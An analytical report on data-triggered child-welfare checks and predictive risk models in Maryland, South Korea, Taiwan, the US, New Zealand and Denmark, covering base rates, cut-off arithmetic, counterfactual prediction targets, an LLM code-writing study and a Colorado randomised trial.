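In Maryland, a match between a recent birth and a list of names from past cases leads to an assessment. The Maryland Department of Human Services' *Birth Match Response Policy* (2025) took effect on September 1, 2025. Under the policy, the department and the courts give the state's health department two lists of names from the past ten years. One lists parents who lost their parental rights because of abuse or neglect that the agency had confirmed. The other lists people convicted of the murder, attempted murder or manslaughter of a child. The health department compares both lists with recent births and sends the matches to the state's social services office.

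That office has 48 hours to check that the parent is the person on the list, and to remove duplicates and babies who are already in care or adopted. A person therefore checks the match, but nobody at this stage considers whether the parent's present circumstances justify a visit.

The local department must open a referral within 24 hours and visit the home within five days. The worker must see the matched parent, the baby and whoever looks after the baby, and must assess any other children living there. The department has 30 days to finish. If the children are safe, it must offer whatever services the family needs to stay together. If they are unsafe, it must take custody and go to court, or arrange a voluntary placement where appropriate.

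Local staff can screen out a match only if "the parent identified was not convicted" or the baby has been adopted. The first ground is badly worded because, read literally, it would let staff screen out most of the matches the policy is meant to catch. Most parents on the termination list were presumably never convicted of killing or trying to kill a child. The drafters probably meant this ground to apply only to parents matched because of a supposed conviction.

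A parent can refuse to let the worker in. If nothing suggests abuse or neglect, the worker records the attempts and assesses the children as far as possible. After three failed attempts to meet the family, staff look for better contact details in the family's food and cash benefit records, and may call the hospital, relatives and former service providers. If all this fails, the department may close the case. A worker who suspects abuse or neglect must file a report, and must call the police if a child seems to be in imminent danger. The policy doesn't specify whether a refusal can itself be a reason for suspicion.

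A birth match has better grounds than most data flags, because a court has already ruled on the parent's past. But the ruling was about another child, perhaps nine years ago, and the parent may have stopped using drugs or left a violent partner since. A two-year limit like Texas's would spare many such parents a visit, but it would also miss some who are still dangerous. Maryland's policy includes no figures on matches, visits or removals. Local staff must send the state a summary of every assessment, though, so the state should be able to count how many flagged newborns were unsafe and how many of those a shorter limit would have missed.

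### Home visits in South Korea

South Korea launched a much broader system in March 2018. According to The Korea Times (2018), the health and education ministries, the national health insurer and the disease control agency share data such as days absent from school. In one early case, an official referred a boy to a social services centre for help with his development and asked the national child protection agency to review the family for suspected neglect.

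The system, now called e-Child Happiness, scans records for signs that a child may be in trouble and sends names to local governments. In one Seoul district in 2021, it used 43 types of data to pick about 100 children, and welfare officers then had to visit each home (Park, *Dongdaemun-gu Conducts Individual Home Visits for Early Detection of Child Abuse*). Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul, checked 36,111 children in the year to the third quarter of 2025, though that total also includes children from other lists, such as those with unregistered births (Asia Economy, *Gyeonggi Province Named "Top Local Government" in Child Abuse Response System Evaluation*).

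The flag starts a visit that is closer to an assessment than to an investigation. According to Asia Economy's *Seongbuk-gu Conducts Comprehensive Survey of At-Risk Children to Prevent Child Abuse*, officials from the local community centre meet the child and the guardian, look at the home and ask what help the family needs. The police and the district's child abuse officers investigate only if the visitors see signs of abuse and report them.

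Officials have sometimes not made the visit. In 2020 the system flagged a Changnyeong County family in which abuse later came to light. Asia Economy's *Changnyeong Child Abuse Household... Registered as a 'Happiness e-um' At-Risk Family* reports that the county had not gone to the home because the health ministry had asked local governments to avoid visits during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In April 2026, after several deaths of young children, the government announced a survey of about 58,000 children aged six or under who had not used medical services. Asia Economy's *"Preventing Another Haedeun"... Government to Survey 58,000 Children Aged Six and Under* explains that the survey focuses on this group because small children normally see doctors often, and 46.8% of the children who died from abuse between 2022 and 2024 were two or younger. Visits began in May, with a target of 30,000 children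 a quarter.

The survey also changed how the system chooses children. According to a health ministry announcement reprinted in KIHASA's *보건복지 소식 광장* (2026), missed check-ups, missed vaccinations and a lack of any medical treatment will become "absolute indicators" in the flagging model. Presumably, such a gap is enough to flag a child, whatever the other data show. If so, the ministry has added a fixed rule to a predictive model. That makes the reason for a visit easier to explain, but it also flags healthy children who haven't needed a doctor.

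The visits have also become stricter. Officials must attach evidence of the check, and a child protection worker accompanies them to the homes of children aged two or under. If a family refuses, officials try twice more on set dates. After that, Asia Economy writes, they may ask the police to investigate, while Financial News (2026) describes the police referral as automatic. On either account, a parent who hasn't been accused of anything can face a police inquiry for refusing a welfare visit.

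In early August 2026 an 11-year-old disabled child in South Korea died from abuse, and the government responded with more automatic rules. The Korea Times describes them in *Korea overhauls child protection system after death of 11-year-old* (2026), an article it says it produced with the help of generative AI. Schools and local governments will share data on children excused from compulsory schooling, as this child had been, and the system will flag high-risk cases for joint inspections twice a year.

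Under another of the new rules, two or more abuse reports about a household within a year will trigger what The Korea Times calls an "automatic priority mandate" to separate the child from the family at once. The government is also changing the law to count reports by household instead of by child. As the newspaper describes the rule, neither report needs to have been confirmed, and it is unclear whether an official can decide against separation. If nobody can, two mistaken or malicious reports would be enough to remove a child, a far heavier consequence than a data flag has in any of the other programmes covered here.

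### Taiwan's linked records

Taiwan runs a similar programme for vulnerable children under six. By 2026 its platform linked 17 information systems, according to the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government oversight body (監察院, 2026). The platform now receives household registration and health insurance records twice a month instead of monthly or quarterly, and vaccination records daily.

According to 監察院, the 2025 version of the procedure allows health staff to refer a family to social services if the parents refuse to vaccinate a child and, after a visit, also refuse to sign a statement saying so. Parents who object to vaccines can apparently clear the flag and avoid that referral by signing. The police have a stricter rule for missing children. An officer may report a child as found only after seeing the child in person and confirming the child's identity. Without such a rule, an officer could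 close a case on a relative's assurance even if nobody had seen the child for months.

### A second look at open cases in New York City

New York City uses a predictive score after an investigation has begun. Since 2018, its Administration for Children's Services has run a "Severe Harm Predictive Model" on open cases to estimate the chance of later physical or sexual abuse. Staff outside the original investigation then review the highest-scoring cases. The Markup, a news organisation, examined the model in 2025 and reported that it used 279 variables and that a high score could lead to more scrutiny of the family.

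This flag cannot send an investigator to a family nobody has reported. At its mildest, it makes a second person read the file, who may notice that the investigator never spoke to the child's doctor. It can also be more intrusive. A reviewer who knows the computer flagged the case as dangerous has a reason to ask for another visit, and the family may never learn why the case has stayed open.

The reviewers also make the model hard to evaluate. If they find serious problems in many high-scoring cases, the model may have picked the right cases, or the reviewers may find more problems in whatever cases they review. The agency could check by giving some randomly chosen cases the same review, without telling the reviewers how each case was chosen.

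### Plans that New Zealand and Denmark stopped

New Zealand considered giving every newborn a risk score. In 2012 the government said it would explore predictive modelling as part of a plan to prevent child abuse. Rhema Vaithianathan, who later led the Allegheny team, had built an early model using records of families on public benefits. Officials then examined whether they could use linked government records to score all newborns.

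They advised that a high score should lead to a closer assessment by a professional, but should not by itself lead to intervention. This would have protected families from losing a child, or having to accept a service, because of a score alone. It would still have sent a professional to assess parents whom nobody had reported, and for those parents the assessment is itself an intervention while it lasts.

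The plan stopped at the testing stage. Officials proposed scoring about 60,000 babies born in 2015 and following them for two years, without acting on the scores, to see whether the predictions came true. Anne Tolley, the minister for social development, rejected the proposal, writing on the papers that these were "children not lab rats".

Her objection is understandable, because officials would have held a list of babies they believed to be in danger and done nothing with it. But acting on the scores would have spoiled the test. If a nurse visits a high-scoring family and the child is fine two years later, nobody can tell whether the nurse helped or the score was wrong. A randomised trial that offered help to half of the high-scoring families would have solved part of this problem, but nobody would have acted on the other half's scores.

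The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, near Copenhagen, planned to look for vulnerable children by giving families points. Reports in 2018 listed 3,000 points for a parent's mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. Divorce also counted. A high total would have alerted social services to the family before anyone had expressed concern.

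Gladsaxe needed new legal permission to combine these records, and the national government had planned to let other municipalities do the same. After public criticism, the government did not go ahead with the legislation, and Gladsaxe never put the model into routine use. South Korea now visits families because of a similar kind of fact, a child's absence from the doctor, but a parent there can find out what is missing and see to it. A Danish parent's 4,000 points might have come from an illness and a missed appointment, or from some other mixture, and the parent could not have cured the illness to lower the score.

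### An offer of help in Allegheny County

Allegheny County scores newborns, but it uses the scores to offer families support. Its Hello Baby programme, which began in 2020, uses birth records and county data on families, such as past child-welfare cases, jail and homelessness, to estimate the chance that a court will place the child in care by the age of three. All parents can use basic services such as information and a helpline. The county offers families with higher scores a local family centre, and those with the highest scores intensive support from a nonprofit.

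Parents can decline the help and can also opt out of the scoring. The county has said it will not use Hello Baby scores in child-protection investigations. Without that promise, the offer would hardly be voluntary, but the promise covers only the score. A support worker who sees an injured child still has to report the injury, so accepting the offer brings one more potential reporter into the home.

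The score could still be wrong about most of these families, but the mistake would do them less harm. A mother who doesn't need the support can ignore a letter or a phone call, though she may resent it. A visit prompted by a Korean toddler's lack of medical records is harder for the mother to ignore, even if her child is healthy.

### What the visits found

South Korea has published enough results to compare different reasons for checking on a child. Before the 2026 survey, officials had visited groups of three-year-olds chosen mainly by age. These surveys did not cover every child of that age, since the groups were much smaller than a full year's births. Lee reported in *Police and Ministry of Welfare Conduct Full Survey* that officials confirmed the safety and whereabouts of 29,061 of the 29,084 surveyed children born in 2015 and found three cases of abuse. Jo reported for Asia Economy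 that a later survey of 26,251 children born in 2017 found four suspected cases and led to services for 383 children, though officials checked some households only by video call or vaccination certificate because of the pandemic.

By September, officials running the 2026 survey had checked over 30,000 children without medical records, linked 8,800 to services and referred 199 cases to the police, according to The Korea Times.

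Another programme checked on children who had a temporary number in government records but no registered birth. 이 (2026) gives the results up to October 2026 in *출생미등록 아동 126명 행방 묘연…아동매매·유기 사건에도 소재 파악 못 해*. The government looked into 2,720 such children and referred 828 to the police, who opened 781 cases after removing duplicates and errors. The police sent 42 of these cases to prosecutors or handled them as child-protection cases.

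For comparison, South Korean authorities received 63,166 reports of child abuse in 2025 and judged 23,648 cases to be abuse, according to the health ministry's annual figures, cited in *지난해 학대로 사망 아동 38명…6살 이하가 55%* (허, 2026).

| What started the check | Number checked or reported | Most serious result | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age (children born in 2017) | 26,251 children | 4 suspected abuse cases | 0.02% |
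| No medical care, aged 6 or under | Over 30,000 children | 199 police referrals | Under 0.7% |
| Birth not registered | 2,720 children | 42 cases sent to prosecutors or handled as child-protection cases | 1.5% |
| A person's report | 63,166 reports | 23,648 cases judged to be abuse | 37% |

(The ministry's own rate for the last row is 41%, which must use a smaller total than all reports.)

The results in the table measure different things. A police referral is only a suspicion, and some of the 199 may be families who refused a visit. But these differences are too small to explain the gap between the last row and the others. A teacher or neighbour who reports a child has usually seen or heard something, whereas a missing vaccination has many harmless explanations. Serious abuse is also rare among children whom nobody has reported, so even a sensible flag will mostly pick out children who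 are not being abused.

The survey of children without medical records seems much better at finding families who need help. Officials linked about 29% of the children to services, compared with 1.5% in the survey of children born in 2017. Part of the difference may come from more thorough visits or a greater willingness to refer. Still, the cases can be serious. 이데일리's *병원 기록 없는 아이 6만명…집에 찾아가 보니* (2026) describes a one-year-old who had no check-ups or vaccinations in its first year. The official found the child poorly nourished and in a bad home environment, with a guardian who had mental health problems. The local government arranged developmental support for the child, and parenting education and counselling for the guardian.

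Without the data flag, nobody might ever have called a hotline about that child, which is the best argument for using one. But the official at the door identified the problem, and the family got services without any finding of abuse. If most useful visits end this way, the threat of a police inquiry is a poor way to begin them, since it gives parents who need help a reason to fear the person offering it. The government can reply that the few parents who are hiding an injured child are also the most likely to refuse. That justifies persisting with a family that won't show the child to anyone, but it is a weaker reason to treat every refusal as suspicious.

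More flags also require more staff to act on them. The Korea Times reports that the government will hire 113 child protection officers, for a total of 863. The current 750 or so would each have had to handle about 84 reports in 2025. Community centre staff make the first visits to flagged children, but these officers handle any suspected abuse. The authorities had been receiving reports since 2021 about the child who died in August 2026, including new ones in the days before the death. Better record matching might have helped earlier, but by the last week the authorities already had the warning and did not separate the child from the family.

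Even a police investigation often fails to establish what happened to a child. Of the 781 cases of unregistered births, police closed 623 without charges and suspended 116, mostly because they had run out of leads. They confirmed that 641 children were alive and 14 had died, but they could not find the other 126. Some clinics had closed and their records had disappeared, and some families had left the country. At least ten of the missing children were in cases the police had not suspended, including some with enough evidence of a crime to involve prosecutors.

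## How often would an automatic trigger be wrong?

In South Korea's 2026 survey, officials referred fewer than 1 in 100 of the children they checked to the police. A predictive risk model uses far more information than whether a child missed a doctor's appointment, so it should be right more often than that. How much more often depends on what share of the children in danger it flags, what share of other children it flags, and how common the danger is. The last of these often matters most, but people tend to overlook it.

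### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of children with the predicted outcome whom a model flags. Specificity is the share of children without the outcome whom it does not flag. Developers can calculate both from past cases with known outcomes. An agency looking at a new flag needs to know how likely a flagged child is to have the outcome. This probability is the positive predictive value, which depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, the share of all scored children who have the outcome.

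The numbers in this example are invented. A flag has a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 92.8%, so it catches 35% of the true cases and wrongly picks out 7.2% of the other children. An agency uses it on 10,000 children who have been reported and 10,000 who have not.

| Illustrative example | Reported children | Unreported children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 10% | 1% |
| Children who will have the outcome | 1,000 | 100 |
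| Correct flags | 350 | 35 |
| False alarms | About 650 | About 715 |
| Children missed | 650 | 65 |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | Under 5% |

The flag is equally good at telling children apart in both groups. But there are ten times fewer true cases to find among the unreported children, and slightly more children to flag by mistake. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

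This flag multiplies a child's odds of having the outcome by 0.35 ÷ 0.072, or about 4.9. A reported child's odds rise from 1:9 to about 1:2, and an unreported child's rise from 1:99 to about 1:20. To be right about half the unreported children it flags, while still catching the 35 who have the outcome, it could raise only 35 false alarms instead of 715.

The gap would probably be wider in practice, because a model built on child-protection records has little data about families with no record. For those families, the model's sensitivity would be lower, as well as the base rate.

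Higher sensitivity alone doesn't solve the problem. *Predictive analytics in child protection* (Munro, 2019) gives an example with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 80% and a base rate of 10%. The instrument flags 27 of every 100 families, and 9 of those 27 are abusive. It misses far fewer abusive families than the flag in the table does, yet two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Munro also describes a study at Harvard Medical School in which most of the staff and students mistook a test's sensitivity for the chance that a patient who tested positive had the disease. A hotline supervisor with a few minutes per referral could easily make the same mistake.

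### Why a good AUC does not rule out false alarms

Developers usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how often a child with the outcome outscores a child without it. Because the AUC compares one child from each group, it stays the same whether the base rate is 10% or 1%. But in the example, nine children reported to the hotline will not have the outcome for every one who will, so 7.2% of the children without the outcome is more children than 35% of those with it.

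If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the model in the example has an AUC of about 0.78, slightly above the 0.76 of both Allegheny's second version and the western county's model. A model can therefore have an AUC that developers call good and still be wrong about two in three of the reported children it flags, and about more than nineteen in twenty of the unreported children it flags.

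### Where to set the cut-off

A flag that is wrong 65% of the time may still be worth acting on if a warranted investigation does much more good than a needless one does harm. Let p be the probability that an investigation is warranted, B the net benefit of a warranted investigation, and C the cost of a needless one. Investigating gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it does more good than harm when

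pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The cut-off moves a long way with the values chosen:

| Benefit of a warranted investigation, compared with the cost of a needless one | Act above | Flag on reported children (35% right) | Flag on unreported children (under 5% right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | Not worth acting on | Not worth acting on |
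| 4 times as large | 20% | Worth acting on | Not worth acting on |
| 9 times | 10% | Worth acting on | Not worth acting on |
| 24 times | 4% | Worth acting on | Worth acting on |
| 99 times | 1% | Worth acting on | Worth acting on |

An agency can justify the flag on reported children only if it believes that a warranted investigation does about twice as much good as a needless one does harm. For unreported children, it has to believe the ratio is more than 20 to 1.

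These figures are averages over all the flagged children, so they make the trigger look more accurate than it is for children near the cut-off. A child who only just reaches the cut-off is less likely to have the outcome than one with the highest possible score. Under the bell curves assumed above, a child at the cut-off has about a 23% chance of the outcome if reported and under 3% if not. Investigating that child makes sense only if B is more than 3 times C for a reported child, or about 37 times C for an unreported one.

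Nobody has measured B and C in the same units, and reasonable people will disagree about them. C includes the family's fear and embarrassment and the caseworker time that could have gone to other families, so it rises when the agency is short of staff. B is smaller than the harm the child faces, because an investigation prevents only some of that harm and causes some harm itself. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a system can predict accurately and still fail to improve anyone's life. If investigations did no good, B would be zero or negative, and no probability would be high enough to justify one.

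An agency that flags the top tenth of referrals has chosen a ratio of B to C, even if nobody there has calculated it.

### What a deployed tool has achieved

Los Angeles County has published the most useful accuracy figures, for a model it began piloting in August 2021. The model scores children in new investigations and alerts supervisors to those in the top 10%. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.83 on 69,403 records held back for testing. Within two years, 56.9% of the children the model would have flagged entered care, compared with 13.8% of all the children. The flagged children made up 40.8% of those who entered care.

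That means about 1,000 flags for every 10,000 children investigated. Roughly 570 of the flagged children entered care and 430 did not. About 810 children who were not flagged also entered care. More than half of the flags were right, which is much better than in the illustrative example.

The Los Angeles model had an easier task than an automatic trigger would. Screeners had already chosen these children for investigation, which raised the base rate. About a third of the children who entered care did so as a result of the investigation already under way, so for them the model was predicting its outcome. If the same sensitivity and specificity held in a population with a base rate of 1%, about 8% of the flags would be correct. A false alarm in Los Angeles also does less harm to a family than one from an automatic trigger would, because the investigation is already open and the alert only brings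 closer supervision.

Base rates can be low among reported children too. Haim and Vaithianathan found that only about 2% of referred children in the western county were removed from home within two years. At that base rate, the flag in the example would be right 9% of the time. In Allegheny's second evaluation, about 8% of the cases under the high-risk protocol led to placement within 180 days. The tool predicts placement over two years, so that figure understates its accuracy, but it gives some idea of how many default investigations do not quickly lead to a removal.

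### The California comparison with Structured Decision Making

An agency that rejects a predictive model will probably use some other instrument, which will make mistakes of its own. Researchers in California compared a model similar to Allegheny's with the family risk assessment from Structured Decision Making (SDM), which caseworkers fill in as part of an investigation. SDM had placed about 7% of children in its "very high risk" group, so the researchers took the 7% with the highest model scores and looked at what happened to each group. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises the results:

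| What happened to the children | Top 7% by the model | Top 7% by SDM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entered foster care | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Had three further referrals | 29.5% | 12.7% |
| Had an allegation substantiated | 33.0% | 12.8% |

Comparing the tools on placement favours the model, because the researchers trained it to predict placement and SDM's designers had a different aim. Substantiation is closer to SDM's purpose, yet the model's relative lead is even larger there. Still, two-thirds of the children the model rated at highest risk had no substantiated allegation in the follow-up period. In *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept*, the Centre for Social Data Analytics describes the model as better at finding children who would have "chronic or intensive involvement" with the system. That description is accurate, but it doesn't mean that the model finds the children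 who come to most harm.

The model's figures may also be too high. When Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues later used the statewide model as a benchmark in Los Angeles, they first dropped several "likely forward-looking predictors", facts that may have entered the records only after the referral, when a model at the hotline could not have used them. If the model in the comparison still included these predictors, its figures were inflated, though perhaps only slightly, since the AUC was still 0.84 without them.

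SDM had a different disadvantage. Nash, the retired judge who ran Los Angeles County's Office of Child Protection, reports in the memo *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (2017) that some caseworkers filled in the form mainly to document decisions they had already made. The researchers therefore compared a computer model with the form as busy people use it. That is a fair test for an agency choosing between the two, but it doesn't show how well SDM's questions would work if staff answered them carefully.

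The same memo cites an earlier validation study, in which 13.4% of SDM's very high-risk families had a child removed after a later investigation within 18 months, far below the 50.3% in the table. The longer follow-up in the California comparison explains some of the difference. Most of the rest is probably due to children who entered care because of the investigation in which the worker filled in the form. A high score for such a child is correct, but it comes too late to trigger the investigation.

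### Alerts for death and serious injury

Placement is fairly common among investigated children. The worst cases are rarer, so when developers try to predict them directly, false alarms outnumber correct flags. Los Angeles tried this before it adopted its present model. Project AURA, a pilot the county completed with the software company SAS in 2014, scored children on the likelihood of a tragic outcome. According to Nash, it correctly identified 171 children and wrongly identified 3,829, so about 4% of its flags were right. The county dropped the project, and seven years later it had a tool whose flags were right 57% of the time. Much of the improvement must come from predicting a far more common outcome.

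Illinois went further and showed such scores to its staff. Its Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) used Rapid Safety Feedback, a program from the Florida nonprofit Eckerd Connects and the company Mindshare Technology. The program gave children reported to the hotline a score from 1 to 100, which the department described as their risk of death or severe injury within two years. *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes the Chicago Tribune's finding, from internal data, that the program assigned more than 4,100 children a probability of 90% or higher and 369 children, all under nine, a probability of 100%.

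These cannot have been real probabilities. If they were, at least 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or suffered a serious injury within two years. Chapin Hall's *Systemic Challenges at Illinois DCFS Contribute to Oversight Lapses* puts the state's rate of death from maltreatment in 2016 at 2.16 per 100,000 children. Illinois has roughly three million children, so about 65 would die this way each year. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, but it is hard to believe they could make up the difference.

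Eckerd Connects replied that a score measured how closely a child matched past victims in the data, not the chance that the child would die or be badly hurt. It said it had corrected the confusing wording on the state's portal. It also blamed errors in the state's data, and said the 4,100 flagged cases were under 3% of the more than 150,000 it had analysed. That share matters for workload, but it doesn't make the alerts accurate. If far fewer than 3% of children die or are badly hurt, most of the alerts will be wrong.

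The explanation about matching shows a more basic problem, which is that the match scores are not calibrated probabilities. The cut-off C ÷ (B + C) works only with calibrated scores, meaning that about 90% of children with a score of 90% have the outcome. An agency that treated these match scores as probabilities would have investigated all 4,100 children, even if it thought a needless investigation did several times as much harm as a warranted one did good.

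The program also missed children. Semaj Crosby, 17 months old, had no high-risk score when she was found dead in her home in April 2017, after at least ten DCFS investigations. One missed death is weak evidence about a model's sensitivity, since every model misses some. In the Los Angeles cases that Nash analysed, SDM had rated 142 of the children who died as high or very high risk and 112 as low or moderate, so this widely used instrument also missed 44% of them. But the Illinois program raised thousands of alarms and still gave no warning in some of the state's worst cases. The department's director, Beverly Walker, said the program "didn't seem to be predicting much" and ended its use (Associated Press, 2017).

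The Tribune found that, in the meantime, the false positives alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* describes a different failure, in which the state referred families with a 99% rating to private agencies whose contracts did not let them refuse. The inspector general argued that such ratings, statistically sound or not, should have prompted staff to consider going to court or providing more services.

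### What "wrong" means when the target is placement

The Los Angeles accuracy figures count a flag as right if the child entered care and wrong if the child did not. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues explain that community members and others they consulted preferred placement in care to substantiation as the measure, because a caseworker largely decides whether to substantiate an allegation, while a removal also involves lawyers and a court. That is an advantage, but the agency still decides which families to take to court, and what it knows about them depends on whether it investigated.

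So some flags counted as false alarms are correct. A child may be abused at home for two years without anyone finding out. Munro cites an estimate that English services hear of only about 10% of maltreatment cases. The agency may also investigate and arrange help that prevents the harm, and the flag then counts as a false alarm.

Some flags that appear correct may also be wrong. A judge may remove a child who would have been safe at home, and as Munro points out, nobody can test the prediction once the child has left. A child may also enter care twenty months after the flag because of something that happened in the nineteenth month. In Los Angeles, nearly two-thirds of the children who entered care did so after a further referral. The developers see the months between flag and removal as time in which the county could have helped, but an investigation triggered automatically on the day of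 the flag might have found nothing to act on.

A trigger would also change its own accuracy figures. Children usually enter care through an investigation, so if a trigger sends investigators to more high-scoring families, more of their children are likely to be placed in care, even if they are in no more danger than before. The positive predictive value would rise, and the agency might take this as proof that the trigger works. The records also reflect which families people choose to report, so they are not a neutral sample of children in danger.

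A flag can correctly predict that a child will enter care even when the current call doesn't justify an investigation. Suppose a man phones the hotline with an invented story about his former partner, whose children have a long agency record. The score is high, and two years later one of the children does enter care. The flag is counted as correct, but the call was false and investigating it would have been needless. The western county's model is especially prone to this problem because it doesn't use the current allegation.

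Many tools also use details from the current report, according to FREOPP, a US think tank. The Los Angeles model has 43 predictors for the current referral, including the type of allegation and who made it. Allegheny added the type of allegation in the second version of its model. These categories help, but "physical abuse, reported by a school" covers both a fresh burn and a fading bruise that the child has already explained.

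### The outcomes nobody sees

Screeners most need to know what will happen to a child if nobody investigates, but the records show this only for children staff screened out.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, state the problem in causal-inference notation. Let X be the facts in a child's record, T the staff's decision (1 if they screened the child in, 0 if they screened the child out), and Y the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome that would have occurred if staff had screened the child out. The agency wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected value of Y(0) for a child with record X. A model trained on all past cases estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under the decisions staff actually made.

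A model's predicted risk can be far below the risk a child would face without an investigation. Suppose staff received 100 referrals about children with identical records. They screened in 80 for investigation, and 16 of those children (20%) were reported again within six months. They screened out the other 20, of whom 12 (60%) were reported again. A model trained on all 100 would give each child a 28% risk of another report. If the investigations prevented many later reports, the risk without one is closer to 60%, and an agency relying on the score would leave alone the children it had helped most.

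One solution is to train the model only on screened-out children:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

This works under two main conditions. Among children with the same record, the decision to screen in must be unrelated to the child's risk. Some children with each kind of record the model will score must also have been screened out. Screeners routinely break the first condition because they hear the caller and investigate the cases that sound worst. In the example, the 80 children they screened in were probably in more danger than the 20 they screened out, so the true risk for the whole group would be above 60%.

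An automatic trigger would break the second condition. Once the agency investigates every child above the cut-off, it stops collecting evidence on what happens to such children without an investigation, so it can no longer tell whether the trigger is right. Human overrides leave some evidence. Allegheny's supervisors screened out 928 high-risk cases in a year, although they didn't choose those cases at random. An agency could leave a random sample of flagged children uninvestigated, but people would object, as New Zealand's minister did, to watching high-risk babies and doing nothing.

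The correction also works badly when the outcome is placement. A child whom nobody investigates is very unlikely to enter care, so the predicted risk of placement without an investigation will be low even for a child in great danger. Zhang and Coston instead use re-referral, which can happen whether or not the agency investigates. But re-referral has the weaknesses that led Allegheny to stop using it as a prediction target.

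The Los Angeles developers trained their model only on children who had been screened in, which is reasonable for a tool that ranks open investigations. At the hotline, the model would score many children like those screeners used to turn away, and it was never trained on such cases.

### When a language model writes the risk model

Analysts increasingly ask large language models to write their statistical code, so a chatbot may end up choosing what a risk score predicts. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would notice that past decisions had affected the outcomes. For the child-welfare part, they built artificial hotline records that resembled Allegheny's and asked each model for code to predict re-referral. They wrote seven versions of the request, with different amounts of guidance, and sent each version to each model 30 times. One of the 11, Anthropic's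 Opus 4.8, also graded the code, and one of the researchers checked a sample of its grades by hand.

With no guidance, none of the 169 usable responses from the six older models estimated the risk without an investigation. Of the 150 responses from five newer models, released by September 2026, 34 (23%) did. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 wrote 24 of those and its Fable 5.1 wrote 7. The other three models wrote the remaining 3, out of 90 responses.

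This test is slightly harsh because the request without guidance did not specify that the agency wanted to know the risk if it did nothing, so predicting the recorded outcome was a reasonable way to answer. Many responses from the newer models also mentioned this problem. In 86 of the 150 responses, the explanation noted that screening affects outcomes, but the code did not account for it. Of those 86, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate the risk without an investigation.

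A little context helped the newer models a lot. When the request described how the agency would use the predictions, nearly all of their responses estimated the right quantity, compared with 51% for the older models. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of responses from both groups did so. Analysts can therefore get correct code if they understand the problem, but otherwise they may get a model that estimates the wrong quantity. An agency cannot count on them to notice the error. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts accepted the outcome measure their AI agent favoured, which researchers had assigned to it at random.

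Even the code that passed this test is correct only if, among children with the same record, screeners' decisions were unrelated to risk. When the request simply told the newer models to train on screened-out children, only 54 of 150 responses named any assumption the method needs, and 29 of those 54 responses came from Opus 5.5.

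## Do caseworkers with a score do better than the score alone?

A model's accuracy figures describe how it performs alone. A caseworker who sees the score has also read the caller's account, which some models don't use, so she may catch some of the model's mistakes. She may also ignore a correct warning. Researchers have tested in several US counties whether staff decide better with a score than without one. The score did not decide anything by itself in any of these trials, so the direct comparison between staff with a score and the score alone comes from simulations.

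### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports the most informative trial, which ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through new referrals. Someone read out the caller's account, and then a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It showed a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of families and no score for the rest. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a decision.

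The model resembles Allegheny's and predicts placement within two years. It uses the family's past records but nothing from the current allegation. Alongside the score, the screen showed the predicted chance of placement, which was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. Staff could ignore the tool, but their notes show that they looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

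Grimon and Mills randomised households in a trial covering 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. A family stayed in its group if someone reported it again, so with few exceptions the comparison families had no score throughout the trial. The researchers counted hospital visits anywhere in the state, starting 30 days after the referral. Hospital visits measure harm better than placement or re-referral does, because the agency has little influence over who goes to hospital.

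| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

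The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. All six kinds of visit fell, but none of the p-values is below the usual limit of 0.05. The 21% fall in injury visits amounts to about 80 fewer visits if half the children were in each group. Its margin of error runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise.

The evidence for a real effect is stronger when the six measures are combined. An index that weights them equally fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children with extreme harm, meaning the worst 1% on this index, fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, a drop of roughly 20 children. That result has the smallest p-value (0.004), but the researchers had not planned the test in advance.

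The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists record their plans before they see results, is partly reassuring. It listed hospital treatment for injuries as an outcome from the start. The researchers added most of the detail in September 2022, six months after the trial ended but before they had the hospital records. The plan included the parts of the combined index but not the index itself. The county also dropped a planned group in which teams would have seen an explanation of the score, so the trial can't show whether an explanation helps.

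### The same number of investigations, but different children

Staff screened in about 30% of the children whether or not they had the score. (Grimon and Mills count all of these as investigations, including less formal assessments.) More surprisingly, a child's score had almost no connection with whether a team screened the child in, even when the team could see the score.

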